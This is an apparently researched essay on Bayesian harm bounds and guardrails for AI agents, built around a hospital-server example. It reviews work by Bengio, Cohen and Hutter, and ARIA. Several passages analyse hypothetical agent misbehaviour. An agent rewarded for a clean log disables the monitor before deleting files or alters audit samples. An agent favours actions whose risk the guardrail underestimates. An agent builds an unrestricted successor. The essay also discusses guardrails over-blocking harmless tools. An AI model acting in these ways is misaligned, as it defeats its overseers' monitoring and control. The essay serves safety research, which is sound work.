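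The posterior predictive is the sum of the last column, about 0.017. With α at 0.05, only the first two theories are plausible and the bound is 0.05. Lowering α to 0.01 makes the third theory plausible too and raises the bound to 0.6. The third theory also has the largest product, so the rule for independent data selects it and returns 0.6.

With α at 0.1, only the first theory passes the cutoff and the "bound" is 0.001, 17 times lower than the posterior predictive. So taking a maximum isn't always more cautious than taking an average, because it leaves out the improbable theories that the average still includes.

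The hospital can't choose whichever α gives a convenient answer. If the three theories have equal priors of one third, a δ of 5% requires an α below 0.05 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.017. The third theory then passes the cutoff, and the bound is 0.6. The hospital can use an α of 0.05 only if it accepts a probability of more than 15% that the bound fails. The weak bound would be 0.012 ÷ (0.05 ÷ 3) = 0.72 for a δ of 5%, and 3.6 for a δ of 1%.

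The cleanup script shows what happens when the bound fails. Its fault theory had a prior of 1% and a harm probability of 10⁻³ per run. To guard against a fault with a δ of 1%, the hospital needs an α just under 10⁻⁴. The bound then stays at 10⁻³ until about 4,600 clean runs have pushed the fault theory below the cutoff, when it drops at once to 10⁻⁹, the risk of a sound script. At that point the posterior predictive is still about 10⁻⁷, ten times the hospital's limit, so a guardrail that averaged over the theories would still block the script. If the script is faulty, the probability of 4,600 clean runs is 1%, the permitted δ. In that case the guardrail starts to approve a script whose harm probability is a million times the bound.

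### The price of a small prior

Nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody knows the true theory's prior. The hospital would have to decide how small a prior the guarantee should cover and set α accordingly. On an infinite list of theories, the priors get arbitrarily small, so no choice of α covers every theory.

If the true theory has a prior of one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below 10⁻⁸. The guardrail then has to block an action if any theory with at least one hundred-millionth of the posterior assigns that action too high a risk. If the most probable theory has a posterior of 1%, as many as 460 million theories could be plausible at once.

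Priors can be much smaller than one in a million. Theorists often give a theory a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A prior of one in a million then corresponds to a program of about 20 bits, less than three characters of text. A theory of the hospital's servers that took only 1,000 bits would have a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address the same difficulty in their own theorem. They suggest letting a trusted mentor, such as a human operator, choose the first actions, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. This prior could give the true theory quite a large weight. The approach helps against theories that the mentor's data contradict. But a theory can match the true one on everything a careful mentor ever does and differ only in its predictions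 about dangerous actions, in which case the mentor's data don't change the odds between the two.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a problem small enough for exact calculation. In a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and receives a random reward from it. Their bandit has 10 arms, each with 10 features that are either on or off. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features are worth a point. An arm's average reward is the number of its "on" features that are worth a point, and the actual reward varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a theory. The agent knows the features of every arm, starts with equal weights for all theories and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each reward. It chooses arms at random, favoring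 those with a higher expected reward.

The bandit explodes if a reward exceeds a fixed limit, which ends the episode. The limit is roughly the expected average reward of the best arm. Pulling an arm whose average reward equals the limit causes an explosion half the time. The probability falls to 16% if the average is one point below the limit, and to about 2% if it is two points below. Bengio and colleagues wanted the agent's reward to conflict with safety, as profits can.

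An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and it also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm. They ran 10,000 episodes at each setting and compared four guardrails. Each one blocks an arm if its estimate of the probability of an explosion exceeds a threshold, but they use different estimates:

- the probability under the true theory, which a real guardrail could not know (the "cheating" guardrail)
- the posterior predictive
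- the probability under the cautious theory, from the rule for independent data
- the highest probability among the plausible theories, for various values of α.

The cheating guardrail prevented almost all deaths, which is what Bengio and colleagues call explosions, when its threshold was low enough. At a threshold of 0.1 the agent died often, even though this guardrail makes no errors. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of an explosion. To keep the risk for a whole episode within 1%, the threshold must be about 0.0004, which is 1% divided by 25. The hospital's 10⁻⁸ came from the same kind of division.

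With the posterior predictive guardrail, the agent also never died at low thresholds. At higher thresholds, it died frequently and generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

The performance of the guardrail based on plausible theories depended strongly on α. With α near 1, it seldom rejected an arm, and deaths were frequent. The agent earned more reward by taking these risks, but at a threshold of 0.1, so many episodes ended early that its reward began to fall. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few deaths and little reward, even at the higher thresholds. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the posterior predictive, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. The rule for independent data was about as restrictive as this guardrail with a low α, although the rule's assumptions don't hold in this experiment.

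The theorem guarantees little at the intermediate values of α where the guardrail was useful. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so the estimate is high enough with a probability of at least 1 − 1,024α. This bound is about 90% when α is 0.0001, but it is negative, and so guarantees nothing, when α is above about 0.001.

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the estimate was at least as high as the true risk, this time letting the agent choose arms at random, with no rejections or deaths. For larger α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But among arms with a 50% chance of exploding, the estimates with a large α were usually too low. The high overall rate came from less dangerous arms, where overestimating the risk doesn't make anyone safer. A developer who reported only the overall rate would miss the underestimates for the dangerous arms.

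The test conditions also favored the method. The truth was always among the theories, the prior was exactly right, and a computer could go through all 1,024 theories at every step. The trade-off between deaths and reward was steep even under these conditions, so it would probably be worse on a real server.

### Over-caution

The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is how to avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it. Some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

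Suppose the hospital buys a new backup tool that the agent has never used. In the true theory, the tool is safe. A second, "gloomy" theory is identical except that the first use of the tool destroys the records. Until someone runs the tool, both theories give the same probability to everything that happens, so the odds between them stay at their prior value. If those odds are a thousand to one in favor of the true theory, the gloomy theory keeps about 0.1% of the posterior even after the data have eliminated all other theories. If α is below that, the guardrail blocks the tool and so prevents the only observation that could refute the gloomy theory. Averaging over theories doesn't help either, because the posterior predictive probability of harm would be about 0.1%, or 100,000 times the hospital's limit.

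Cohen and Hutter had built a safety proof on exactly this kind of theory. Their paper describes an idealised agent that takes the most probable theories until they cover some large share of its posterior, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case reward among those theories. For any event E that has never happened, there is a gloomy theory in which the world is as it really is until E, and all rewards are zero afterwards. As long as this theory is in the agent's set, the agent sees nothing to gain from causing E. It chooses something else or lets a mentor choose. If r is the share of the posterior that the agent leaves out, w the prior weight of the truth and c the prior odds of the gloomy theory against the truth, then

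> P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − r ÷ (c × w).

If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, a failure probability of 1% requires an r of 10⁻⁷. The proof uses the same supermartingale argument.

This theorem is attractive because nobody has to define E. It covers every event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory, including catastrophes the designers never thought of. If the mentor would never cause such a catastrophe, the agent probably won't either. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail requires someone to specify harm, but it works with any agent.

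Cohen and Hutter also proved that their agent eventually earns at least as much as its mentor, while the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. Their result doesn't limit how long this takes. The agent can also earn more than its mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin between two actions that earn 1 and ½, and the agent learns to favour the better one.

The imitation paper by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda applies a similar caution to human behaviour instead of the environment. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) summarises the approach: the imitator does not act when it has no basis for predicting what the human would do. Bengio and colleagues adapted their result about plausible theories from a theorem in the imitation paper.

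They suggested limiting over-caution by having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, and Ebtekar and Cohen have since taken this idea furthest. In their design, real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −L, for some large L. An agent that has long received good rewards so has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over until the agent's confidence recovers. A mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from what the mentor does.

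Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does at least about as well as its best mentor at all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. Ignoring constants, that allows 10,000 exceptions in the first million steps. They also prove that the agent never causes E before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K + a constant), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this bound doesn't get worse when the truth is complex and so has a tiny prior.

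But the constants matter, because the proven limit on how often the agent hands over to a mentor for safety reasons is proportional to L. If it takes a 100-bit program to recognise a catastrophe, L has to be more than 10³⁰. In practice the agent may hand over far less often, but the theorem doesn't rule out a mentor having to approve everything the hospital's agent does for as long as the hospital exists.

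Ebtekar and Cohen name further limits. No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent cannot tell good surprises from bad ones, so it also avoids harmless achievements that none of its mentors could manage. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might then be unable to stop that successor.

Caution seems to have some unavoidable downside. Most bandit algorithms explore freely because their designers assume that a single mistake can do only limited harm. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) instead allows actions to do arbitrarily large harm, so the expected loss from one wrong choice can be infinite. The paper's first impossibility result depends on this.

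In their 2026 safety argument for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues have the guardrail limit the increase in risk instead of the total risk. It compares the log-odds of harm if the system answers with the log-odds if it abstains, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. They set the threshold conservatively to allow for errors in the estimates. Limiting the increase removes one source of over-caution. If the hospital's disks have a 1% chance of failing today whatever the agent does, a limit of 10⁻⁸ on the total risk would block every action, while a limit on the increase would not. The change doesn't help with the new backup tool, because under the gloomy theory using the tool causes the harm.

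### Computing the posterior

The other main obstacle is that all these bounds assume someone can compute the posterior. In the bandit example, with its 10 features, a computer could go through every theory. With 50 features there would be about 10¹⁵ theories, and a theory of how a hospital's servers behave would need far more than 50 yes-or-no parts.

Bengio and colleagues propose amortized inference, in which a developer trains a neural network to estimate the posterior directly instead of solving each Bayesian calculation from scratch. Training takes a lot of compute, but each estimate afterwards is quick, which matters because a guardrail has to check every action before it is taken. They point to earlier work in which networks learned posteriors over causal graphs and over the hidden variables of language models, and take this as a sign that the approach is feasible. Slower sampling methods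 could supplement the network.

Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, argues that more computing power can bring a network that approximates the posterior closer to the true one, so the method "only" requires unlimited computation and not unlimited data. Safety could then improve as AI becomes more powerful. More computation does improve the approximation, but it cannot by itself lower a bound that is high because the data don't distinguish the true theory from one that predicts more harm.

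To apply the main theorem, the guardrail also has to find the plausible theory with the highest risk, which Bengio and colleagues call much more difficult than estimating the posterior. If α is 10⁻⁸, that theory may hold one hundred-millionth of the posterior weight, so random sampling from the posterior would find it about once in 100 million draws. The search therefore has to be directed at dangerous theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network for this too, and adapting optimization methods that gradually concentrate the sampling on the best candidates.

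Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, the announcement of a talk by Bengio, raises the question of whether training could leave errors in the network that make the estimated risk too optimistic, and whether an agent might learn to find these loopholes. A natural-language description of harm also has to become a variable with definite probabilities. People cannot label enough examples, so Bengio and colleagues propose that the system learn to translate sentences into formal statements and keep a probability distribution over each sentence's possible meanings.

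A theory that explains all the data is usually too large to handle. People weighing a risky decision think of short explanations of how it could go wrong, and Bengio and colleagues would like bounds that need only partial explanations like these. Such bounds might also remove the requirement that one of the theories considered be right about everything.

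## When the world model is wrong

The Bayesian harm bound holds only if the guardrail's list of theories includes the true one. For a hospital's servers, the true theory would have to correctly describe every timing quirk and every habit of the staff, so it is unlikely to be on any list that people or computers could handle.

### When no theory on the list is true

Bengio and colleagues note that if the observations are independent and the true theory is not among those considered, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. These are the theories with the smallest relative entropy, meaning they lose the least log probability on an average observation. That is a sensible standard for prediction in general, but a rare harm hardly affects the average.

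Suppose one action in a million corrupts some patient records through a clash between two commands. The hospital has two theories, neither exactly right. The careful theory has the correct rate for this hazard. The smooth theory puts the rate at one in a billion, but it describes ordinary matters, such as how long commands take, slightly better. Its advantage is 0.001 nats (units of natural logarithm) per observation, meaning it gives a typical observation about 0.1% more probability. After 10,000 observations the advantage adds up to 10 nats, so the data favour the smooth theory by e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1.

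The smooth theory stays ahead even when the hazard occurs. Each occurrence shifts the odds by a factor of 1,000 (6.9 nats) towards the careful theory, but the smooth theory gains 1,000 nats over the million or so observations between occurrences. The guardrail therefore ends up underestimating the hazard's probability by a factor of 1,000, however many times the hazard occurs. If the smooth theory had given the hazard zero probability, the first occurrence would have ruled the theory out, but only after the harm.

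Taking the highest estimate among the plausible theories helps only briefly. If the two theories start with equal weights and α is 10⁻⁸, the cautious theory no longer counts as plausible after about 18,400 observations, or less than a week at a million actions a year. The proof that the true theory keeps its weight assumes that this theory is on the list. When it isn't, every cautious theory on the list can steadily lose weight.

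*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the harm bound, argues that nobody can check this assumption independently. Verifying that the list includes a theory that is right about harm requires verifying that the world model is adequate, which was the original safety problem. The hospital can at least test its theories against its logs, but in the example those tests would favour the smooth theory.

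One remedy is to add theories, perhaps a continuum with one for every possible hazard rate. Each theory may then have a prior weight of zero, and convergence becomes what Bengio and colleagues call "a delicate problem". David Freedman showed in 1963 that a posterior can converge on something false even when the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth. His examples need observations with infinitely many possible values. In 1965 he proved that failure is typical in such cases, in the same topological sense in which Belot found miscalibration typical. Persi Diaconis and Freedman found in 1986 that the problem can arise even when estimating the centre of a set of noisy measurements, with priors that a statistician might reasonably choose.

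In simpler families, where the theories differ only in a fixed number of parameters, the posterior converges to the true values if some smoothness conditions hold. Its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. This still requires the true theory to belong to the family.

### Harm that the log does not show

Even a list of theories that includes the true one may include a false one that no amount of data can rule out. The gloomy theory about the new backup tool was one example, and it made the guardrail too cautious. Bengio and colleagues describe a pair of theories that could make it too permissive. The two differ only in whether H means that harm has occurred or that the records show harm.

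Suppose the hospital's guardrail learns about harm from a monitoring log. While the log is accurate, the theory about the log and the theory about actual harm give every entry the same probability, so the odds between them stay at their prior value however many entries there are. If harm occurs and the log shows none, the theory about the log predicts that entry, while the theory about actual harm might give such an error one chance in a thousand. The odds then move a thousandfold towards the wrong theory, and later accurate entries do not move them back.

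An agent could exploit this. If it proposes to stop the monitor and then delete old files, the theory about actual harm might put the risk at 90%, while the theory about the log might put it at almost zero. An agent rewarded for a clean log has a reason to look for such actions.

The harm bound still offers some protection. With a probability that approaches 1 as α approaches 0, both theories remain plausible until the log fails, and the guardrail uses the higher of their estimates. If tampering with the log also counts as harm under the right theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, whenever it comes.

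The protection may not hold when failures go unnoticed. Suppose the two theories start with equal weights and α is 10⁻⁴. After one wrong entry, the right theory has a posterior of about 10⁻³ and passes the cutoff. After a second, its posterior is about 10⁻⁶ and it no longer passes. The hospital could restore a sample of files each week, compare them with the log, and correct wrong entries before the guardrail learns from them. But an agent that can alter the log may be able to alter the sample too.

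### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a theory is nearly right, meaning that for every state of the servers and every action, its probability for any event at the next step is within e of the true probability. Its error in the probability of harm over T steps can be much larger than e, but it is bounded.

To find it, imagine a series of worlds. World 0 follows the real probabilities throughout. World 1 follows the theory for the first step and reality afterwards, world 2 follows the theory for the first two steps, and so on up to world T, which follows the theory all the way. Neighbouring worlds differ in a single step. From whatever state that step leads to, both worlds continue by the same real probabilities, so the chance that the whole sequence includes harm is the same number between 0 and 1 in both. The average of such a number changes by at most e when the probabilities of events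 change by at most e. Going from world 0 to world T takes T such changes, so

> |P(harm within T steps in the model) − P(harm within T steps in reality)| ≤ T × e.

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this kind of result a simulation lemma. If the agent takes 1,000 steps and the harm probability must be accurate to within 10⁻⁶, e can be at most 10⁻⁹. The bound is close to the best possible. If a model omits a hazard that occurs with probability e at every step, it gives a harm probability of zero, while the real one is 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ, which is almost T × e when that product is small. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion harm-free observations for each kind of situation to rule out an overlooked hazard with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per step.

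A low average error is not enough for a safety guarantee. Suppose a model is completely wrong about one state that makes up one in 10,000 of the logged observations and perfect about the rest. Its average error is 0.0001, but a new agent might enter that state every day because the model wrongly predicts something good there.

In practice, errors often accumulate more slowly than the lemma allows. Many are unrelated to harm, and a nightly reset to a known state can stop errors about temporary files from carrying over to the next day.

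The lemma also gives a weaker harm bound when the true theory is not on the list, provided that some listed theory has an error of at most e per observation, whatever has happened before. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* says that the harm bound has no approximately correct fallback in this case, and Bengio and colleagues do not prove one, but it follows from the lemma. If the good theory were true, it would drop out of the plausible set with probability at most δ, as long as α is less than δ times its prior. Its errors can add at most T × e to this probability over T observations. So with probability at least 1 − δ − T × e, the good theory remains plausible throughout, and the true risk of each action is at most the highest plausible estimate plus e. The condition on e is demanding, because keeping T × e within 1% over a million observations requires an e of at most 10⁻⁸.

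### Sets of probabilities

A modeller can use a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that expresses Knightian uncertainty, instead of demanding such accuracy. The distributions have no weights, so a guardrail uses the highest probability of harm that any of them gives, rather than an average.

Take the script that may have a hidden fault. If the engineers can defend only a range of 1% to 10% for the fault and 10% to 50% for harm given the fault, and keep the 0.1% for harm without it, the probability of harm lies between

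> 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.2% and 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%.

With a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the script. For a sequence of actions, the guardrail calculates the bound backwards from the last step, assuming the worst distribution in the set at each step. If the set contains every distribution within e of some model, the bound over T steps can exceed the model's estimate by up to T × e. Credal sets therefore include accumulated errors in the bound but don't remove them.

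Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of learning with such sets. In its simplest form, each hypothesis is a set of distributions and may describe only one aspect of the world. One hypothesis might be "no command from the agent's account can change the offline archive". It is true as long as reality is in the set, however the rest of the hospital behaves. The learner chooses the policy with the best worst case. The aim is to show that the learner eventually does at least as well as any true hypothesis on its list guarantees. This requires a true and useful constraint, whereas the Bayesian harm bound requires a complete true theory.

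Realizability is thus easier to satisfy, but the sets still have to be wide enough. If the hospital's set leaves out the way the records actually get lost, the worst case is too optimistic. If the set allows the staff to do anything at all, the worst case may be certain harm, even if the agent does nothing.

### Abstaining and auditing

A guardrail can refuse to give an estimate when its model seems to be failing. Ammann proposes run-time monitoring that checks whether new observations fit the mathematical model and reports anomalies that might affect safety. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proponent's defence of the approach, calls such monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This objection seems too quick, because the guarantee is conditional on the model, so it makes sense to keep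 checking the model against new observations.

Monitoring works only if the model's failure becomes visible before the harm does. In the example with the smooth theory, ordinary observations would not reveal the failure. Abstaining also has to be safe. A hospital can choose not to run a script, but a power grid still needs a controller. For such systems, Ammann suggests combining the main controller with a monitor and a backup controller and certifying the three together.

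The other response is to write the model in a form that people can inspect. Unlike the purely statistical methods, this lets people find a kind of failure that has never happened and so appears in no log. For example, an engineer who reads a list of the ways to lose a backup may notice that one is missing.

Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that safety requires a model of this kind. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. After 120 correct answers, a user still has no reason to trust the 121st, because each entry is a separate fact. A pocket calculator deserves more trust because a short argument shows that its method works for every pair of numbers, and tests can confirm that the device follows the method. Worden thinks a large neural network is like the table and wants world models to be ordinary software or symbolic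 AI.

His claim that no general property of a large network can be proved is too strong as a principle. Existing verifiers can prove that some networks keep their outputs within limits over a whole range of inputs, although these networks are far smaller than language models. His worry still applies to a learned world model of the size an open-ended agent would need.

### What Safeguarded AI set out to build

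ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme tried to combine several of these responses. In the programme's 2024 thesis, Dalrymple described a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the consequences of another system's actions and keep that system within agreed limits. The plan had four parts:

- AI models would propose pieces of a mathematical world model and a safety specification, and people would review every change.
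- The modelling language would handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty.
- Other AI models would search for a proof that the agent meets the specification, and a small, formally verified program would check the proof.
- A further training process would turn a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify.

The proof would cover infinitely many starting conditions, while a test covers only a sample. The thesis's example specification again measures harm relative to doing nothing. Its limit of 10⁻⁴ is 10,000 times looser than the hospital's per-action limit.

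Dalrymple wanted at least one demonstration in a narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds, such as balancing electricity grids or running clinical trials. It had to beat existing operations in performance and robustness. He hoped success would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside such systems.

The programme changed course in November 2025. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. He had come to think it more likely than not that no team would be selected, because he expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary capabilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this part to tools for modelling and proof. The same reassessment later led it to drop the next phase of physical applications. Ammann,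 who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, says the programme now tries to make society more resilient also because international agreement to rely on gatekeepers has become less likely.

As of December 2026, ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to the programme's website. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Energy grids and clinical trials are still among the possible demonstrations, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027.

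### Can anyone build the models?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that detailed models of the physical world are out of reach, and that even a perfect model would lack the starting data it needs. Dickson thinks that a model of the serious threats from AI would have to include human bodies and minds. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't mislead anyone, for example, the modeller would have to know who will read it and in what context. In 2024, after years of work, scientists at Google finished mapping about one millionth of a human brain. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same resolution would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

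Worden likewise holds that a world model has to cover the social and mental worlds, since much of the harm from AI happens through people. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits are fundamental as well as practical, and reports that having a system check the meaning of its own output is NP-complete even in simplified forms. That result concerns the hardest cases. Checking whether probabilities are consistent is also NP-complete, but solvers handle many practical instances.

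Proponents reply that they never promised perfect prediction. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the ARIA programme, objected to Dickson that the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues calls for a quantified limit on risk, not a failure rate of 0%. The model doesn't have to be detailed either. It can be a sound over-approximation, which allows everything that could happen in reality and usually much that couldn't. If the agent is safe in the over-approximation, it is safe in reality. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives this as the goal of the programme's theory teams, which included one led by Kosoy until that project closed.

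For the hospital, the list of what a staff member might do can contain every command their account permits. If no ordinary account can write to the offline archive, a proof that the archive survives holds regardless of staff psychology.

But if one administrator does have permission to erase the archive, the over-approximation has to allow for the erasure, and the worst-case probability of losing the records is 1. Restricting the specification to harm that would not have happened without the agent fails if the agent can send the administrator messages, because its message might prompt the erasure. To get a useful bound, the hospital would have to model how people respond to persuasion or restrict what the agent can say to them.

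Critics pressed this point in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be both feasible and informative. The post names AI systems that are good enough at exploiting human psychology to be unsafe to talk to as a case for guaranteed safe AI, and a critic asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The critic also asked what share of valuable work would remain if such systems were restricted to tasks that people can verify. One answer is Dalrymple's later estimate of 5 to 12% of GDP, which would be a very large market but would exclude most of the economy.

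The reply is much stronger for software, where the program's text is a precise description of most of what has to be modelled. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* argues that attacks consisting only of "sending bits through wires" have a bounded attack surface. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Some critics agree about software. A commenter who called most of the field's proposals immature or "vaporware" still thought that AI could help to secure software, and the speaker of *Formal Verification is Overrated* likes formal verification as one part of a portfolio.

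Dickson also predicted that AI would advance too late to help much with formal verification. This now looks wrong for finding proofs, as ARIA's change of course suggests. But his objection is still serious for the models themselves, because a better prover doesn't measure the state of a brain or discover an unknown way to lose a backup. Ammann expects that as proof search improves, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully.

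The programme's aims are more modest outside software and well-understood machines. Ammann suggests that for scientific models of the climate, epidemics or the economy, researchers may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. Consistency is easier to check, but several consistent models can all leave out the same hazard.

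## From a single estimate to a long deployment

Even if nearly all of the model's risk estimates were correct, the hospital could still take on far more risk than it agreed to, because the agent influences which estimates get used.

### When the agent chooses

Suppose an agent has 10,000 ways of doing a task, each with a true 1% risk of serious harm. The guardrail's estimator is right about 9,990 of them but puts the other ten at 0.01%. The guardrail allows any action with an estimated risk below 0.1%. If the agent proposes an action at random, the guardrail blocks it 99.9% of the time, so the chance of harm per proposal is one in 100,000. If the agent instead proposes the action with the lowest estimate, the guardrail always allows it, and the chance of harm is 1%, which is ten times the 0.1% limit and 1,000 times the risk from a random proposal.

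The agent needs no bad intentions for this. It may simply have learned to prefer actions that get approved.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in business decisions. A manager who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof, which works equally well for risks. Let a be the action with the lowest estimate and b the action that is truly safest. Then a's estimate is no higher than b's, and a's true risk is no lower than b's, so

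> risk(a) − estimate(a) ≥ risk(b) − estimate(b).

If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, because the errors don't affect which action is truly safest. The left-hand side therefore averages at least zero, so the chosen action is on average at least as risky as estimated. It is riskier than estimated, on average, if errors ever lead the agent to a worse action.

The effect grows with the number of options. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chosen option's estimate is too favourable by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.54 with ten and about 3.85 with 10,000. If the guardrail's estimates are typically off by a factor of three in either direction (a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude), the lowest of ten estimates is typically too low by a factor of six, and the lowest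 of 10,000 by a factor of more than 80.

The average disappointment is largest when the options have equal true values. If three options have true values spaced one standard deviation apart, it falls from 0.85 to 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding an error in their simulation. Errors that all the options share also cause less disappointment, since they don't affect which option looks best. But a shared error can make every estimate too low, which is a different problem.

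A related effect in auctions is the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. It also lists a version that affects language models. When a system generates many answers and keeps whichever a learned reward model scores highest, the score keeps rising with the number of answers, while the true quality peaks and then falls.

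Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, using Bayes' rule. Suppose actions of this kind typically have a risk of 1%, and their true risks vary as much, on a logarithmic scale, as the estimator's errors do. An estimate of 0.01% should move halfway back towards 1% on that scale, to about 0.1%. If the true risks don't vary at all, as in the example with 10,000 actions, the estimate should go all the way back to 1%. A correctly adjusted estimate equals the average true risk of the actions that receive it, given all the other estimates. If an agent chooses an action using only these adjusted estimates, its choice doesn't bias the estimate of that action's risk.

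Ben-Haim objects by asking where the necessary probability distributions come from. The protection also fails if the agent has information about the errors that isn't available to the estimator.

Other statisticians have corrected for the selection itself. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, show that when an option is chosen because it looked best, the usual estimate of its value is biased and the usual confidence interval is unreliable. They construct intervals that remain valid after the selection, and estimates that are as likely to be too high as too low. These methods suit a researcher who knows how the option was selected, but the hospital may not know how its agent chooses. A guardrail also needs an accurate value for the chosen option, and according to *Valuing Winners* (2026), the best correction for that purpose differs from the best correction for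 finding the best option.

### Errors that hold for every action

In the example, the average error over the 10,000 actions is only 0.001 percentage points. The largest error is 0.99 points, about 1,000 times as much. A small average error limits the risk from an agent that proposes actions at random, but an agent that can choose may always end up with the largest error. The guarantee therefore needs a uniform bound, one that holds for every action the agent could choose:

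> risk(a) ≤ estimate(a) + margin, for every a.

The guardrail then allows an action only if its estimate plus the margin is within the limit. Any action that passes is safe enough, regardless of how the agent found it.

How large must the margin be? Suppose the agent can choose among N actions, and the chance that any particular estimate is too low by more than the margin is at most q. The chance that at least one of them is too low by that much is at most N × q, so keeping it within δ requires q ≤ δ ÷ N. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, a sufficient margin is

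> σ × √(2 ln(N ÷ δ)).

If δ is 1% and the estimator is again typically off by a factor of three, the formula gives a safety factor of about 33 for a single action fixed in advance and about 430 for 10,000 actions. The safety factor grows slowly with the number of actions, N, but N can be enormous. An agent that writes its own scripts can choose among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ scripts of only 1,000 bits, which raises the safety factor to about 10¹⁹. No guardrail could approve anything with such a margin. To reduce it, the hospital could restrict the agent to a short list of commands, or find an argument that limits the errors of whole classes of scripts together.

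The formula also relies on the errors being normally distributed far into the tails, where nobody has data. It would not have predicted the ten bad estimates in the example.

The Bayesian harm bound has the right form for a long deployment because its single δ covers all actions and all times together. If the hospital could compute the bound exactly and the bound's assumptions held, the agent's freedom to choose would not weaken it. But a trained network only approximates the bound. Bengio and colleagues assume only that the Predictor in the Scientist AI design is accurate on average over the queries that arise in use, and they accept that it may be overconfident on rare queries, which a more selective agent could make common.

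The one-sided calibration condition from earlier requires that, in every relevant kind of situation, harm occur no more often than estimated. This condition can cover selection if "this agent chose this action" counts as one of those situations, but the hospital then has to check the condition again whenever it changes the agent.

### Risks that add up

Even exact estimates don't make a long deployment safe. In the exploding-bandit experiment of Bengio and colleagues, a risk of 0.1 at each of the 25 steps adds up to about 93%. In general, if hᵢ is the risk at step i given that no harm has happened before,

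> P(harm within n steps) = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

The hospital got its budget of 10⁻⁸ per action by adding up the separate risks, which gives an upper limit on the total risk known as the union bound. For 25 steps at 0.04% each, the bound is 1%, and the exact figure for independent steps is 0.995%. For 25 steps at 10% each, the bound is 250%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

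The union bound can also be far too loose when many small risks come from the same hazard. Suppose 1,000 jobs in one night depend on the same drive, which has a 0.1% chance of being faulty, and every job causes harm if it is. The union bound adds the 0.1% risk of each job and gives 100%. The true chance of any harm is 0.1%, because harm occurs only if the drive is faulty. A hospital that used the union bound to keep the total risk within 1% would allow only ten jobs, though it could run all 1,000 within that limit.

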